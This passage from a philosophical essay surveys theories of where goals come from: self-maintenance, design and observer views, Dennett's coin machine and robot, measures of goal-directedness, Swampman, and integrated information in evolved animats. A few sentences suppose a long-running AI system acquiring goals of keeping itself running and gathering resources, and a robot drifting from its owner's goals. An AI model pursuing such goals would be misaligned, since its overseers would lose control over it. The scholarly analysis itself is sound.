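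### Functions that depend on goals or possibilities

Gualtiero Piccinini handles reproduction and self-sacrifice more directly. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini define functions as regular contributions to the goals of organisms, and list four biological goals: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Semen therefore has a function because it contributes to reproduction, and the bee's sting has one because it helps others. Neither case requires treating anything larger than the individual as the organism.

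Their theory does not require a history of selection either. If a new mutation lets a bacterium digest an unfamiliar sugar, they say the trait is functional immediately. But the contribution must be regular, which excludes lucky accidents. If a headache sends someone out to buy painkillers and a bomb destroys their office while they are gone, headaches do not gain the function of protecting people from bombs.

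Piccinini had to revise the theory because of an example from Elselijn Kingma. A full stomach may stop digesting because its owner is running hard or because poison has paralysed it, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. In *Teleological Functions*, Piccinini answers that organisms have limited resources and sometimes have to put one function before another. A runner's body diverts blood from the stomach to the muscles, whereas the poisoned stomach isn't idle for the sake of another function.

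In *Function Drives Structural Development*, Piccinini adds the example of skin grafts. After surgery, blood vessels in the graft connect with the patient's, and new vessels grow into the graft, guided by chemical signals and pressure differences. He argues that these abilities did not evolve for skin grafts but still perform their function there. A selectionist could reply that they evolved to restore circulation to damaged tissue, and that a graft is similar enough to count as a case of this.

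The theory has a more basic limitation as an account of where goals come from, because it explains functions by starting from goals. Corey Maley and Piccinini call these goals objective in *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*. Dong and Piccinini describe biological goals as those that populations must pursue to continue existing, which doesn't show that reproduction is a goal of each member. *Functional Mechanisms*, a chapter setting out the theory, also allows nonbiological goals, which are any other goals that organisms pursue. The theory therefore still needs an account of what it is for an organism to pursue something, and self-maintenance is one candidate.

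Bence Nanay (2011), in *Function, modality, mental content*, avoids history in a different way, by making a trait's function depend on modal facts, which are facts about what could or would happen. Roughly, a heart is for pumping because, in circumstances not too different from the actual ones, its pumping would contribute to the organism's fitness. This is true even of a heart too damaged to pump, so the theory allows for malfunction without reference to the heart's ancestors or to other hearts.

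Part of Nanay's case is that selectionist theories are circular. They say that a heart's function is what earlier traits of the same type did, but we may need to know what a damaged organ is for before we can classify it as a heart. *Two arguments for the etiological theory over the modal theory* (Leahy and Huber, 2017) defends the selectionist side with an account of how traits lose their functions, and argues that the modal theory has internal problems. Artiga argues that the property Nanay defines is not the one scientists attribute when they say a trait has a function.

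It is also difficult to say which possible circumstances are close enough to count. Almost any effect would help in some situation, and Mossio and colleagues raise a similar objection to an older theory that defined functions by their tendency to promote survival. Even if Nanay can answer this objection, his theory measures benefit by fitness without explaining why fitness should be an organism's goal. The theory could still help explain how a signal can be false without a history of selection, which is how Nanay uses it in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*.

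### Does existing have to be good?

Van Hateren objects that calling survival a genuine goal assumes existing is better than not existing. This objection seems to apply to the self-maintenance view more than to any other. Saborido and colleagues reply that their norms are facts about what a system must do to keep existing, and are not derived from any moral principle.

But many things can exist only under certain conditions. An ice cube melts if it doesn't stay below freezing, but melting is not a failure. Defenders of the view can reply that the ice cube does nothing to keep itself cold, while a cell's own activity maintains the conditions it depends on. This difference is real, but it is less obvious why it would make the cell's death a failure.

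Adaptivity seems to help explain a cell's goals, since a cell that reverses a fall in sugar is treating some conditions differently from others. But a mutant bacterium that swims away from food also treats conditions differently. If its responses set the standard, its goal is to avoid food, and it achieves that goal even while starving. Defenders of the self-maintenance view judge it by survival instead, so they count it as failing. Their reason is that everything about the cell, including its responses, depends on the network of processes that starvation would destroy.

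They can make this choice without assuming that survival is good, provided that "failure" means only that the system's activity has not maintained the conditions it depends on. Van Hateren's objection then loses its force, but the theory is also weaker than talk of what an organism "ought to do" suggests. Some defenders make a stronger claim. Saborido and Moreno, for example, write that life brings with it norms that "instantiate objective values". That claim needs a separate argument, because showing that a cell's activity sustains the cell does not by itself show that the cell's survival has value.

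## The views that goals are given by designers or attributed by observers

A corkscrew is for opening bottles because people make and use it to open bottles. Most people would similarly say that if a thermostat or a chess program has a goal, the goal is really its maker's or owner's. This account works well for tools, but it doesn't explain where the makers and owners get their own goals.

### Purposes from outside

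John Searle gave this common view a general form. A screwdriver's mass and chemical composition are intrinsic features, meaning it would have them even if nobody had ever noticed it. Being a screwdriver is an observer-relative feature, because it depends on people using the object or regarding it as a screwdriver. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle argued that all functions are observer-relative, even biological ones. Hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks, and the pumping keeps animals alive, but he held that we call pumping the heart's *function* only because we value life. On his view, if we cared above all about thumping noises, the heart's function would be to make them.

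Selectionists would deny that the heart's function depends on what anyone values, since on their theory its history makes pumping its function. Searle himself made an exception for the original intentionality of human minds. In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, Nanay (2006) summarises the argument as saying that a computer's states are parasitic on the programmer's intentionality.

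Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, defends a version that grants plants and animals ends of their own. For Aristotle, a natural thing contains the source of its own characteristic changes. An oak feeds itself, grows and reproduces because of what it is. A bed, as a bed, contains no such source. It can burn, but only because it is wood. Fourie classes advanced AI systems with the bed, even if they contain feedback loops and can modify themselves, because their ends come from design, training and deployment. Different people may also impose different, sometimes conflicting, ends on the hardware, the model and the service that runs on it.

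Fourie's account also covers goals that nobody chose. Aristotle called something hypothetically necessary if it is required for a given end. A system with a long-term task will often need resources and will need to keep running, whether or not its designers thought of this. On Fourie's view, these subsidiary goals follow largely from the imposed end, so they do not show that the system has a nature of its own.

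Some things are partly natural and partly artefacts. Sheepdogs are eager to herd because shepherds bred them to be, yet a sheepdog seems to want to herd in the same way that it wants to eat. If so, an animal can get a goal from people's purposes and still have it as its own. An Aristotelian could answer that breeders only redirected a nature that dogs already had. That seems right, but the design view does not explain what gave dogs that nature.

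### The coin machine in Panama

If every goal came from a designer, the designer's goals would have to come from another designer, and so on without end. Searle stops the regress at the human mind, whose intentionality he attributes to the causal powers of the brain. He does not explain which powers these are, or why a machine could not have them.

Daniel Dennett's argument begins with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. The argument first appeared in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, a chapter of his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, and *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) gives a fuller version. A quarter puts the machine's mechanism into a certain state, which Dennett calls Q. Some worthless metal slugs also put it into Q, and it occasionally rejects a good quarter. We count these as mistakes only because the people who built and use the machine want it to detect quarters.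 Nothing in the mechanism makes it a quarter-detector rather than a quarter-or-slug-detector.

Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were made from the same stock as American quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell them apart. The mechanism works as before, but now a quarter-balboa is the right coin and an American quarter is a slug.

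Dennett asks what state Q means when the machine accepts its first balboa. If the new owners chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas, he thinks this first acceptance is correct, even if the counter still shows the 1,435,792 coins it accepted in the United States. If the machine arrived in Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing. But people nearby might gradually come to rely on it, and it would then become a balboa-detector without anyone deciding that it should. Dennett takes this as a problem for Searle, because the original designers may not have known about this use and the new users may never have formed a definite intention.

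This fits the view that a tool has only derived goals, but Dennett thinks the same reasoning applies to the frog. In his example, scientists rescue an endangered population of frogs and keep them in a zoo with no flies, where the keepers launch food pellets past them. The frogs snap at the pellets and thrive, and after some generations none of them has ever seen a fly. Frogs that detect pellets better eat more and leave more offspring. Eventually selection has favoured the frogs' eyes because they detect pellets, though there is no exact moment at which the frog's signal stops being about flies.

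Dennett extends this to people with the example of a tribe whose word "glug" refers to an explosive gas in their marshes. All the glug they have come across is methane. If visitors show them acetylene and they call it glug, nothing they have said or done determines whether they are making a mistake, because "glug" could mean methane or gaseous hydrocarbons in general, and both are natural kinds. Dennett concludes that when two interpretations of a function are equally well supported, "there is no fact of the matter" about which is right.

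### The robot and the sleeper

The coin machine is so simple that few people would credit it with goals of its own, so Dennett's second thought experiment uses a much more capable artefact. Suppose you want to see the year 2401, and the only way is to have your body frozen in a capsule that keeps you cold for about four hundred years. A capsule fixed in one spot, even a well-chosen one, couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there, so you put yours inside a giant robot that can find energy and avoid danger.

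You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. It needs sensors to monitor its surroundings and its own condition. Other people have had the same idea, and their robots compete with yours for energy. Your robot must judge when to cooperate with the other robots, some of which will try to exploit it. It will work out subsidiary goals that you could not have foreseen, and may spend a century on one of them. Another robot may persuade it to give up its mission and do something that leads to your death.

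Someone who thinks that artefacts can have only derived goals must say that the robot's goals are still the sleeper's, however far it strays. Dennett calls this view "client centrism". He points out that, on Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, we are in the robot's position. Natural selection built human bodies as survival machines for genes, which cannot themselves respond quickly to events. So if the robot's goals are merely derived from the sleeper's, ours are derived from our genes'. Dennett wrote in 1987, as quoted by Nanay, that our intentionality is "highly derived", in just the same way as that of robots, maps and books.

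Dennett still considers human goals real. In 1995 he recommended accepting that the meaning the robot finds in its world would be "exactly as real as the meaning you enjoy". In his view, a goal that comes from something else can become the agent's own as the agent deals with problems during its lifetime. He thinks this happens gradually, so it is a mistake to look for the moment when derived goals become original ones.

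Many philosophers ignored this argument. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett writes that their reaction dumbfounded him, because biologists do not dispute that bodies are products of a process that tracks the "interests" of genes. But one can accept the biology and still doubt what Dennett infers from it.

Nanay argues that an outside explanation is not enough to make something derived. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it, but this does not make its whiteness derived. The case for calling a computer's function derived is stronger because, in his view, a programmer's designing it to do a calculation is enough to give it that function. He denies that selection does the same for a heart, because he thinks selectionists can classify hearts only by their function. They can't classify them by shape, because a fish's heart has a different structure from a crocodile's, and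 a malformed heart is still a heart. They can't rely on common descent either, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share an ancestry but belong to different types.

If Nanay is right about classification, his argument shows that selection and a programmer fix functions in different ways. It does less to show that our goals are original, because it would mean that selection cannot fully explain what our minds are for, and it provides no other explanation.

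### A source with no goals of its own

Selectionists have a simpler reply to Dennett. A goal can be derived only from something that already has one. Selection has no goals, so organisms can't derive theirs from it. If selection gives organisms goals at all, those goals are original.

Millikan's *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* does not use the terms "original" and "derived", but its account supports this reply. She holds that nature does not represent its purposes, except insofar as some of its creatures do, and that it does not do anything like reasoning from beliefs to a plan. What selection has selected for is still a matter of historical fact. She accepts some indeterminacy here, as with the peacock's tail, which is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. But such conflicts are local, and she warns against concluding that the history is indeterminate because the evidence about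 it is.

The selectionist reply seems to be right about the word "derived". The genes' interests are as-if goals. A thermostat has its goal only because its owner has one, but a person does not have a genuine goal only because a gene has one. The two cases also differ in whether the goal still depends on its source. Turning the dial changes the thermostat's goal at once, and moving the coin machine to Panama changes which coins count as mistakes. But if selection began to favour people who dislike music, nobody who loves music today would stop wanting to hear it as a result.

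However, the same is true of the robot. If the sleeper died without the robot's noticing, the robot would go on looking for energy and avoiding its rivals. Its goals came from the sleeper, but they no longer depend only on the sleeper's having them. The robot is therefore more like a person than a thermostat, as Dennett said, even if "derived" is the wrong word for both. Dennett's argument shows that coming from a designer is not by itself a reason to deny that the robot or the person has goals, but it does not establish that either has them.

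### The intentional stance

Dennett's claim that there may be no fact about what something is for is part of a more general view about attributing goals. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use physics, which always works in principle but is often impractical. We can take the design stance, assuming the thing will do what it was designed to do. Someone who knows an object on the ceiling is a smoke alarm can predict that it will sound when there is smoke, without knowing how it works. Or we can take the intentional stance, treating the thing as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what would achieve its goals, given its beliefs.

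An intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this third way, regardless of what is inside it or how it came to exist. Dennett would say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early if it regularly plays that way, even if its program contains no such instruction. A thermostat is also an agent in a minimal sense.

Dennett thinks the patterns behind these predictions are really there, so goals are not only in the mind of the person predicting. In one of his stories, scientists study two black boxes joined by a wire. Pressing button *a* on one box always makes a red light flash on the other, and pressing button *b* always makes a green light flash. The scientists can trace every electrical step, but cannot find anything that all the messages producing red have in common. Each box holds a computer with its own large store of facts, and different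 people programmed the two computers independently. Button *a* makes the first computer send a true statement, and button *b* makes it send a false one. The second computer checks the statement against its own facts and flashes red if it is true or green if it is false. Nobody can explain the pattern without mentioning truth, although every step in it is physical.

The same could apply to goals. Someone who follows every muscle movement of a hungry mouse may not see that its routes through a maze all lead to cheese. The observer decides whether to look for this pattern but does not create it.

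Some critics still think that Dennett attributes goals too easily. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, favours a stricter "unity condition". Roughly, a goal can legitimately explain a range of behaviour only if no single mechanism explains the same range. This excludes the thermostat, since one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

Millikan asks why the intentional stance works at all. If the ink marks on the visible corner of a sheet of paper resembled some streets in Stockholm, you would expect the rest of the sheet to resemble the rest of the city only if you thought somebody had made it as a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions by an animal are a reason to expect more only if something has shaped it to behave sensibly. She concludes that the intentional stance depends on the design stance. Her argument persuasively explains why we may trust our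 predictions. It also suggests that successful prediction is evidence that a thing has goals, not what having goals consists in.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned the idea behind the intentional stance into a measure of goal-directedness. They define behaviour as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that it optimises a given utility function (reported in Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*). A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. The definition applies to a variable in a causal model, such as the direction a mouse turns.

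Suppose that a mouse is in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and that it can smell which end. We compare two predictions of its next move. One supposes that the mouse is trying to reach the cheese, allowing for the rate of mistakes that best fits its behaviour. The other supposes that it moves at random. The score is the average of

log₂ P(move | trying to reach the cheese) − log₂ P(move | moving at random)

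If the mouse goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the score is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that moved at random would score 0.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. They begin with cases where the definition seems to fail. If the maze has no cheese, wandering at random is as optimal as any other route. The same is true if a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse, or if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns.

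These cases are weaker objections than they may seem. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system cannot be goal-directed towards a utility function that it cannot affect, so the mouse in the maze without cheese scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score there, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. But they are equal only because none of them is goal-directed towards that utility function at all. In the black hole case, Rajcic and Søgaard say that the answer depends on how we model the mouse's choices. If the utility function counts only whether the mouse ends up in the hole, the score is again 0. If it also counts how quickly the mouse gets there, a mouse that runs straight in may score more. The scores can differ because they measure goal-directedness towards different utility functions, and anyone who asks about the same function should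 get the same score.

Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that such problems "could easily be addressed". Tom Everitt and colleagues, for example, suggest first finding out what a system is capable of, then comparing its behaviour with the best it could do given those capabilities.

The missing cheese reveals a fault in the definition, though nearly the opposite of the one they describe. A hungry mouse may be searching for cheese in an empty maze, just as a salmon may still be trying to reach a stream that has dried up. The definition gives the mouse a score of 0 because nothing it does there can succeed. But we could find out whether the mouse wanted cheese by putting some in the maze. What it would then do is a fact about the mouse, so the case counts against measuring goals in a single environment but not against measuring them objectively.

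Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about how specifically to describe a goal is more serious. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. We can always add another condition to make the description of a goal more specific, and they doubt there is a general way to tell which description is right.

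Experiments can rule out some descriptions of the mouse's goal, for example if the mouse loses interest when we replace the cheese with cream cheese or a yellow sponge. There may well be other descriptions that nothing the mouse would do could separate. In that case the mouse's goal is not that specific, and an observer who insists on one of them is mistaken. We can describe the goal in more or less detail, but that does not make it a matter of opinion.

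Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss a maze with two mice, where each mouse's best move depends on what the other does. The calculation soon becomes intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a practical obstacle, and they acknowledge that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

Other researchers look for goals inside a system instead of in its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard tested this approach by training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then training another program to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that systems can realise the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no recognisable trace. That is a lot to infer from one kind of artificial task, and they accept that the program's limitations may explain the result.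 Researchers could probably also tell the networks apart easily by giving them something to sort.

A better argument for the observer's role is that someone has to choose the utility function. Any behaviour that follows a fixed rule is optimal for some function, because we can write one that gives the highest value to whatever the rule produces. A mouse that always turned left would be optimal for a function that values left turns. The definition gives no reason to prefer a function that values cheese, though we usually dismiss the left-turn kind as contrived. An objective rule for choosing between functions, perhaps one that favours simpler ones, might solve this problem.

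This measure would not exclude the marble in the bowl. We can treat the direction in which the marble rolls as the variable and use a very simple utility function that gives lower positions a higher utility. The marble always rolls downwards, so it scores higher than the mouse that finds its cheese nine times in ten. The score is objective in the ordinary sense, because two observers who used the same model would agree on it. But it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, and as-if goals can predict behaviour perfectly.

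## Whether history or present structure decides who has goals

Any measure of behaviour must give the same score to two systems that behave alike in every situation. Yet one might have goals and the other not, because of differences in their history or internal structure. A thought experiment and a computer simulation help separate these two factors. In the thought experiment, a person and his duplicate have the same structure, but only the person has a history. In the simulation, small networks evolved under the same selection rule and performed equally well, but their wiring differed.

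### A duplicate without a past

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson thought the copy could not recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and would mean nothing by the sounds it made.

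Ruth Millikan had described a similar duplicate in 1984. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she explains that Davidson was concerned with the duplicate's lack of a personal past, while she was more concerned with its lack of an evolutionary one.

Suppose the duplicate is standing in cold water and wades towards a dry bank. His heart pumps blood, but he has no ancestors that selection could have favoured for having hearts that pump. Nor did selection or learning favour the brain state that sends him towards the bank. So on the selection view, his heart has no function, this brain state is not a desire, and reaching the bank is not his goal.

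If learning counts as a kind of selection, he will soon start to acquire functions. But according to the theory, he still has no goals when he first sets off for the bank, and many people find that very hard to believe.

### Is the intuition false?

Karen Neander argued that we should not trust our intuitions about such a case. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye exists without natural selection or some other process of design, so we habitually infer a function when something looks designed. This habit works for real animals, but it misleads us about an imaginary creature that came together by chance.

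This is more convincing for the duplicate's eyes than for his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many philosophers think consciousness depends only on the present physical state of the body. If they are right, the duplicate can have a sensation of red, and it presumably seems to him that something is red. But if something seems red to him, he represents it as red. Selectionists can answer, as Dretske did, that consciousness also depends on history, or they can answer that a creature can be conscious without representing anything.

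Neander and Millikan compare the case with water. People in 1700 could imagine water without hydrogen, but it was not a real possibility, because water is H₂O. Similarly, we may think we can imagine a duplicate with beliefs and desires only because we do not realise that a history is essential to beliefs and desires.

To show why history might be essential, Millikan uses the idea of a *real kind*, a group whose members are alike for a good reason, so that we can learn about most of them by studying a few. Students can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Human beings form a real kind for similar reasons. Davidson and his duplicate also form one, but only because they have the same inner constitution.

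These two kinds support different inferences. We could infer from the duplicate that Davidson is tall and speaks French with an accent, but we could infer only general things about him from other people, such as that he probably has a salivation reflex. Millikan argues that no real kind includes both the duplicate and the rest of us, except the kind *physical object*, so the science of human psychology does not apply to the duplicate. She also thinks that nothing determines whether the duplicate is using his brain correctly. If his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. She concludes that he does not think at all.

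Millikan's argument explains why a discovery about people in general would not automatically apply to the duplicate. But we could study him directly, and would presumably find that he looks for food when hungry. Her point about correct use also concerns his organs more than his goals. If the duplicate slips on the mud and slides back into the water, he seems to have failed to reach the bank, whether or not any part of him has malfunctioned. Millikan would deny that he was trying to reach it, but this does not follow from his organs' lack of functions.

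Millikan recognises that the dispute might be verbal. William James described a group of campers who walked around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk kept turning to face them. They disagreed about whether they had gone around the squirrel, but only because "going around" can mean two things that usually happen together. Similarly, ordinary thoughts have an evolutionary and a personal past, and they depend on how the brain works and responds to the world now. The duplicate has only the present features, so perhaps we can decide whether to call what he does "thinking".

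### Is the intuition irrelevant?

Whether swamp people have desires may be a moral question as well as a verbal one. Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, says that he used to dismiss the intuition as Millikan does. Then a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill swamp people and eat them. Swamp people might be conscious, but so are cows, and most people think it is permissible to kill cows because cows do not make plans or engage in projects. Without desires, swamp people would not make plans either. Papineau agreed that killing them for meat would clearly be wrong.

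In this 2001 paper, Papineau therefore argued that the intuition may well be true but does not matter. He took teleosemantics to claim only that, in the actual world, the states that play the role of beliefs and desires are states with a history of selection. He compared this with the chemical theory of water. A thirsty traveller in an imaginary desert would drink a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition, and this is no objection to chemistry, which describes what water is made of in the actual world. Similarly, we might care about a duplicate's plans even if those plans had no history. Whether we should call his states "desires" would depend on how the English word works, and Papineau thought teleosemantics did not need to settle this.

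This defence works only if creatures without the right history are imaginary, and Papineau accepted that plenty of real ones would refute his theory. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that evolution itself must have produced such creatures. Suppose a mutation gives a simple animal a new inner state, which occurs when a certain object is nearby and makes the animal respond in a way that helps it survive. Its offspring inherit the state and behave in the same way. According to Peters, teleosemantics implies that the state represents the object in the offspring but not in the parent, because only the offspring's state has a history of selection.

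Gradual evolution does not remove the problem, since some animal must still have been the first to have each useful state, however slightly it differed from its parents. Peters is right that real animals can have useful states with no history of selection for them. But his example is less troubling than Davidson's, because few people have firm intuitions about whether such a simple animal represents anything. A selectionist can say that the state was useful first and became a representation later.

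Peter Schulte objected to the comparison with water. "H₂O" tells us what water is because its molecular structure explains why water behaves as it does. "The liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth" also describes water, but it doesn't tell us what water is. A history of selection does not seem to explain a brain state's present behaviour in the way that molecular structure explains water's, since the duplicate's brain states have no such history and behave just like Davidson's. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had a related worry that Papineau's theory had become hard to distinguish from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role.

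In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) answers Schulte but gives up his earlier neutrality, saying that the duplicate "definitely wouldn't represent". He now argues that we need to explain why certain features occur together in so many animals. Animals that represent things can usually recognise them under varied conditions, have a range of signals for different circumstances, and improve their responses by learning. These abilities have evolved together in many separate lineages because selection repeatedly favoured animals that could fit their behaviour to their circumstances. Papineau concludes that this kind of history is the essence of representation.

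Papineau treats aerial insectivores, such as swallows and insect-eating bats, in the same way. They share sharp senses, large mouths or beaks and the ability to swoop, because selection shaped them all for catching insects in flight. He says that nothing can be an aerial insectivore without this kind of history. So a chance duplicate of a swallow would not be one, even while catching and eating flies in mid-air. That is hard to accept, unless "aerial insectivore" is only a label for a group with a common evolutionary explanation. But then we can know that an animal is outside the group without knowing what it is doing or trying to do. Papineau allows that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today.

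### What the duplicate's present structure can settle

Van Hateren thinks the duplicate has the same goals as Davidson. In the same surroundings, it would have the same internal estimate of its fitness and the same prospects. Its history would explain how it came to exist, but not what it is pursuing. He regards this as an advantage over selection theories. Other theories that need little or no history, such as some versions of the self-maintenance view, can also give this result, so the case does not help us choose between his theory and those.

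History is harder to ignore when a goal concerns a particular person. The duplicate may set off to see "his" wife, although he has never met her. If she had a twin he could not tell apart from her, his present brain and abilities would not determine which woman he wanted to see. For Davidson, his marriage would determine this. Millikan argues that only history can determine which thing a thought is about. Even Papineau, when he sets out the case *for* the duplicate, allows some doubt about whether he could think of Davidson's wife. By contrast, the duplicate needs no past dealings with the dry bank to walk towards it, because he can see it. So he may have many of Davidson's goals, but not all.

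### Evolving two kinds of network

*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes an experiment that varied structure instead of history. An animat is a simulated animal, here controlled by a small network of on/off elements. Each network could have up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them. The animat lived in a world 16 units wide and 36 high, where blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right. It could move one unit sideways at each step, and its task was to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its fitness was the number of blocks it handled correctly.

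The researchers started 50 separate populations of animats whose elements were unconnected. Over 60,000 generations, the program selected the fitter animats and made random changes to the genes that specified their networks. Animats in 13 of the 50 populations evolved to achieve perfect scores.

Six of these 13 lines had recurrent connections, which let an element's output loop back and influence it later. The other seven were feedforward, with signals travelling only from the sensors towards the motors. The nearly even split suggests that loops gave no great advantage in this task, although 13 is a small sample.

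In a harder task, the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid those of sizes 4 and 5, which required more memory. This time they evolved more integrated networks, plausibly because a loop can keep a signal going, while a feedforward network needs extra elements to delay it. Albantakis says integrated networks use fewer elements and connections and are more flexible, which is an advantage when resources are limited.

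In the easier task, an observer could describe every perfect animat as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, and selection had favoured all of them for doing this. Albantakis nevertheless argues that the feedforward animats lack something necessary for having goals of their own.

### Why integration might matter

She begins with a measure of how much information a network's inner states carry about the world beyond what its sensors are registering at that moment. A simple camera scores zero, even if it copies more than 10 million bits, because it adds nothing to its input. In a similar task, larger animats with ten hidden elements scored only about 0.6 bits. But even a high score would not show that the animat used the information. An investigator has to choose which features of the world to look for, and the result is meaningful to the investigator.

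Albantakis therefore looks for information in how the parts of a network affect one another. An AND gate, for example, switches on only if both its inputs are on. If the gate is on now, only one of the four possible combinations of its two inputs can have just occurred. The gate's present state constrains what its inputs were, whether or not anyone is measuring them. It can also constrain what the elements it feeds will do next.

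*Integrated information*, written Φ, is roughly the amount of this mutual constraint that disappears if we cut a network in the least damaging way. If a cut loses nothing, Φ is zero. Φ is always zero for a feedforward network, because at least one part is not constrained by the rest. In one of the recurrent animats, two hidden elements constrained each other, so separating them would lose some of that constraint. The sensors did not belong to this integrated part because no other element influenced them, and the motors did not belong because they influenced no other element.

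According to Albantakis, the two hidden elements therefore formed a unit with its own boundary. Any boundary we drew around elements of the feedforward network would be arbitrary. If a genuine goal has to belong to the system itself, there must first be a system, so she concludes that only an integrated network could have a goal of its own.

She does not claim that the recurrent animat has intrinsic goals. Its integrated part has at most three mechanisms (each of the two hidden elements, and the pair acting together), and she thinks intrinsic goals would require an enormous number. In her view, integration is necessary for having goals but not enough.

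Albantakis is right that a system cannot have its own goals unless something makes it a system. But a boundary might come from something other than loops between elements, such as a bacterium's membrane. An animal with a feedforward nervous system inside a body that feeds and repairs itself would have a boundary. If it moved towards food whenever it was hungry, it would be odd to deny that it had a goal merely because its nerves contained no loops. Albantakis could answer that the integrated system was then the whole body, but this would make the wiring of the brain much less important.

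### Objections to integrated information

Albantakis accepts that a feedforward network with enough elements and time could in principle solve any task. A long chain of copies, one for each step of the task, can replace a loop if each copy passes signals only to the next. The chain may need dozens of elements to do what two did before, but it can produce the same behaviour for as long as the task lasts. Unlike the original network, the chain has a Φ of zero.

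In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this point against integrated information theory, which is mainly a theory of consciousness. If a feedforward network can produce the same behaviour as an integrated one, including the same reports of experience, then no behavioural experiment can show that integration is what matters. The same argument applies to goals, because looking inside two networks to find out which one has loops does not tell us which one has goals.

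Defenders reply that whether a system has goals depends on what it is as well as what it does. This position is coherent, and selectionists cannot easily object to it, since they think Davidson and his duplicate have different goals even though they behave identically. But defenders still need a reason to think that integration determines whether a system has goals.

A second objection is that Φ can be high in systems that do nothing interesting. Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that a large grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, accepted that such a grid could be conscious. Albantakis holds that Φ is only a necessary condition for having goals, so she does not have to say that the grid has any. But the example suggests that a system can be highly integrated without being anything like an agent.

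The measure is also impractical for large systems, because finding the least damaging cut means comparing a huge number of possible cuts. There are 127 ways to divide a network of 8 elements into two parts, but about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways to divide the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Researchers can calculate Φ for an animat, but for brains they must rely on approximations or indirect predictions.

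Integrated information theory remains influential but highly controversial. In 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, a label other researchers considered unfair. In 2025, a large collaboration published a study testing what this theory and a rival predict about brain activity when people consciously see something. The results challenged both theories. For example, supporters of integrated information theory had predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, but the researchers did not find it. The study tested the theory as an account of consciousness, so it leaves open whether a system needs integration to have goals.

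### Which verdicts could evidence change?

The table shows what goals these systems would have under each view. Some entries are inferences, since van Hateren does not discuss the animats and Albantakis does not discuss the duplicate.

| View | Davidson's duplicate | Recurrent animat | Feedforward animat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | none at first | disputed, but its network has selected functions | the same as the recurrent animat |
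| Estimated fitness | the same as Davidson | none | none |
| Self-maintenance | mostly the same as Davidson | none | none |
| Integrated information | the same as Davidson | none, but it meets one condition | none |
| Dennett's intentional stance | the same as Davidson | catching small blocks and avoiding large ones | the same as the recurrent animat |

On the second and third views, the animats have no goals because they do not estimate their own fitness or maintain themselves. The computer program copies them and keeps them running.

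Everyone already agrees about what the duplicate would do, so watching him would not settle whether he has goals. Evidence about ordinary organisms could help. Papineau's latest argument for denying representation to the duplicate depends on the claim that selection explains why the features of representation occur together. The argument would be much weaker if any system able to do certain tasks must have all these features, however it came to exist. Van Hateren's verdict depends on whether people have an internal estimate of fitness. If they do not, his theory would deny genuine goals to Davidson as well as to the duplicate, which would be a good reason to reject it.

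More experiments with animats could show whether difficult tasks still favour loops when networks have hundreds of elements. We would learn when integrated networks evolve, but not whether a network must be integrated to have goals. To test that, researchers would need an independent sign of a goal that was present in one network and absent from another that behaved identically, and it is hard to see what that sign could be.

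## Whether training can give an artificial system goals of its own

Albantakis's animats got their networks through selection among random changes. Most artificial networks get theirs through training, which lies somewhere between selection and design. People choose the task and how to score it, but an automatic process sets the numbers that determine what the network does, and usually nobody knows in advance what mechanism will result. The design view and the selection view therefore both seem to apply to a trained system, and they can imply different goals for it.

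### How training changes a network

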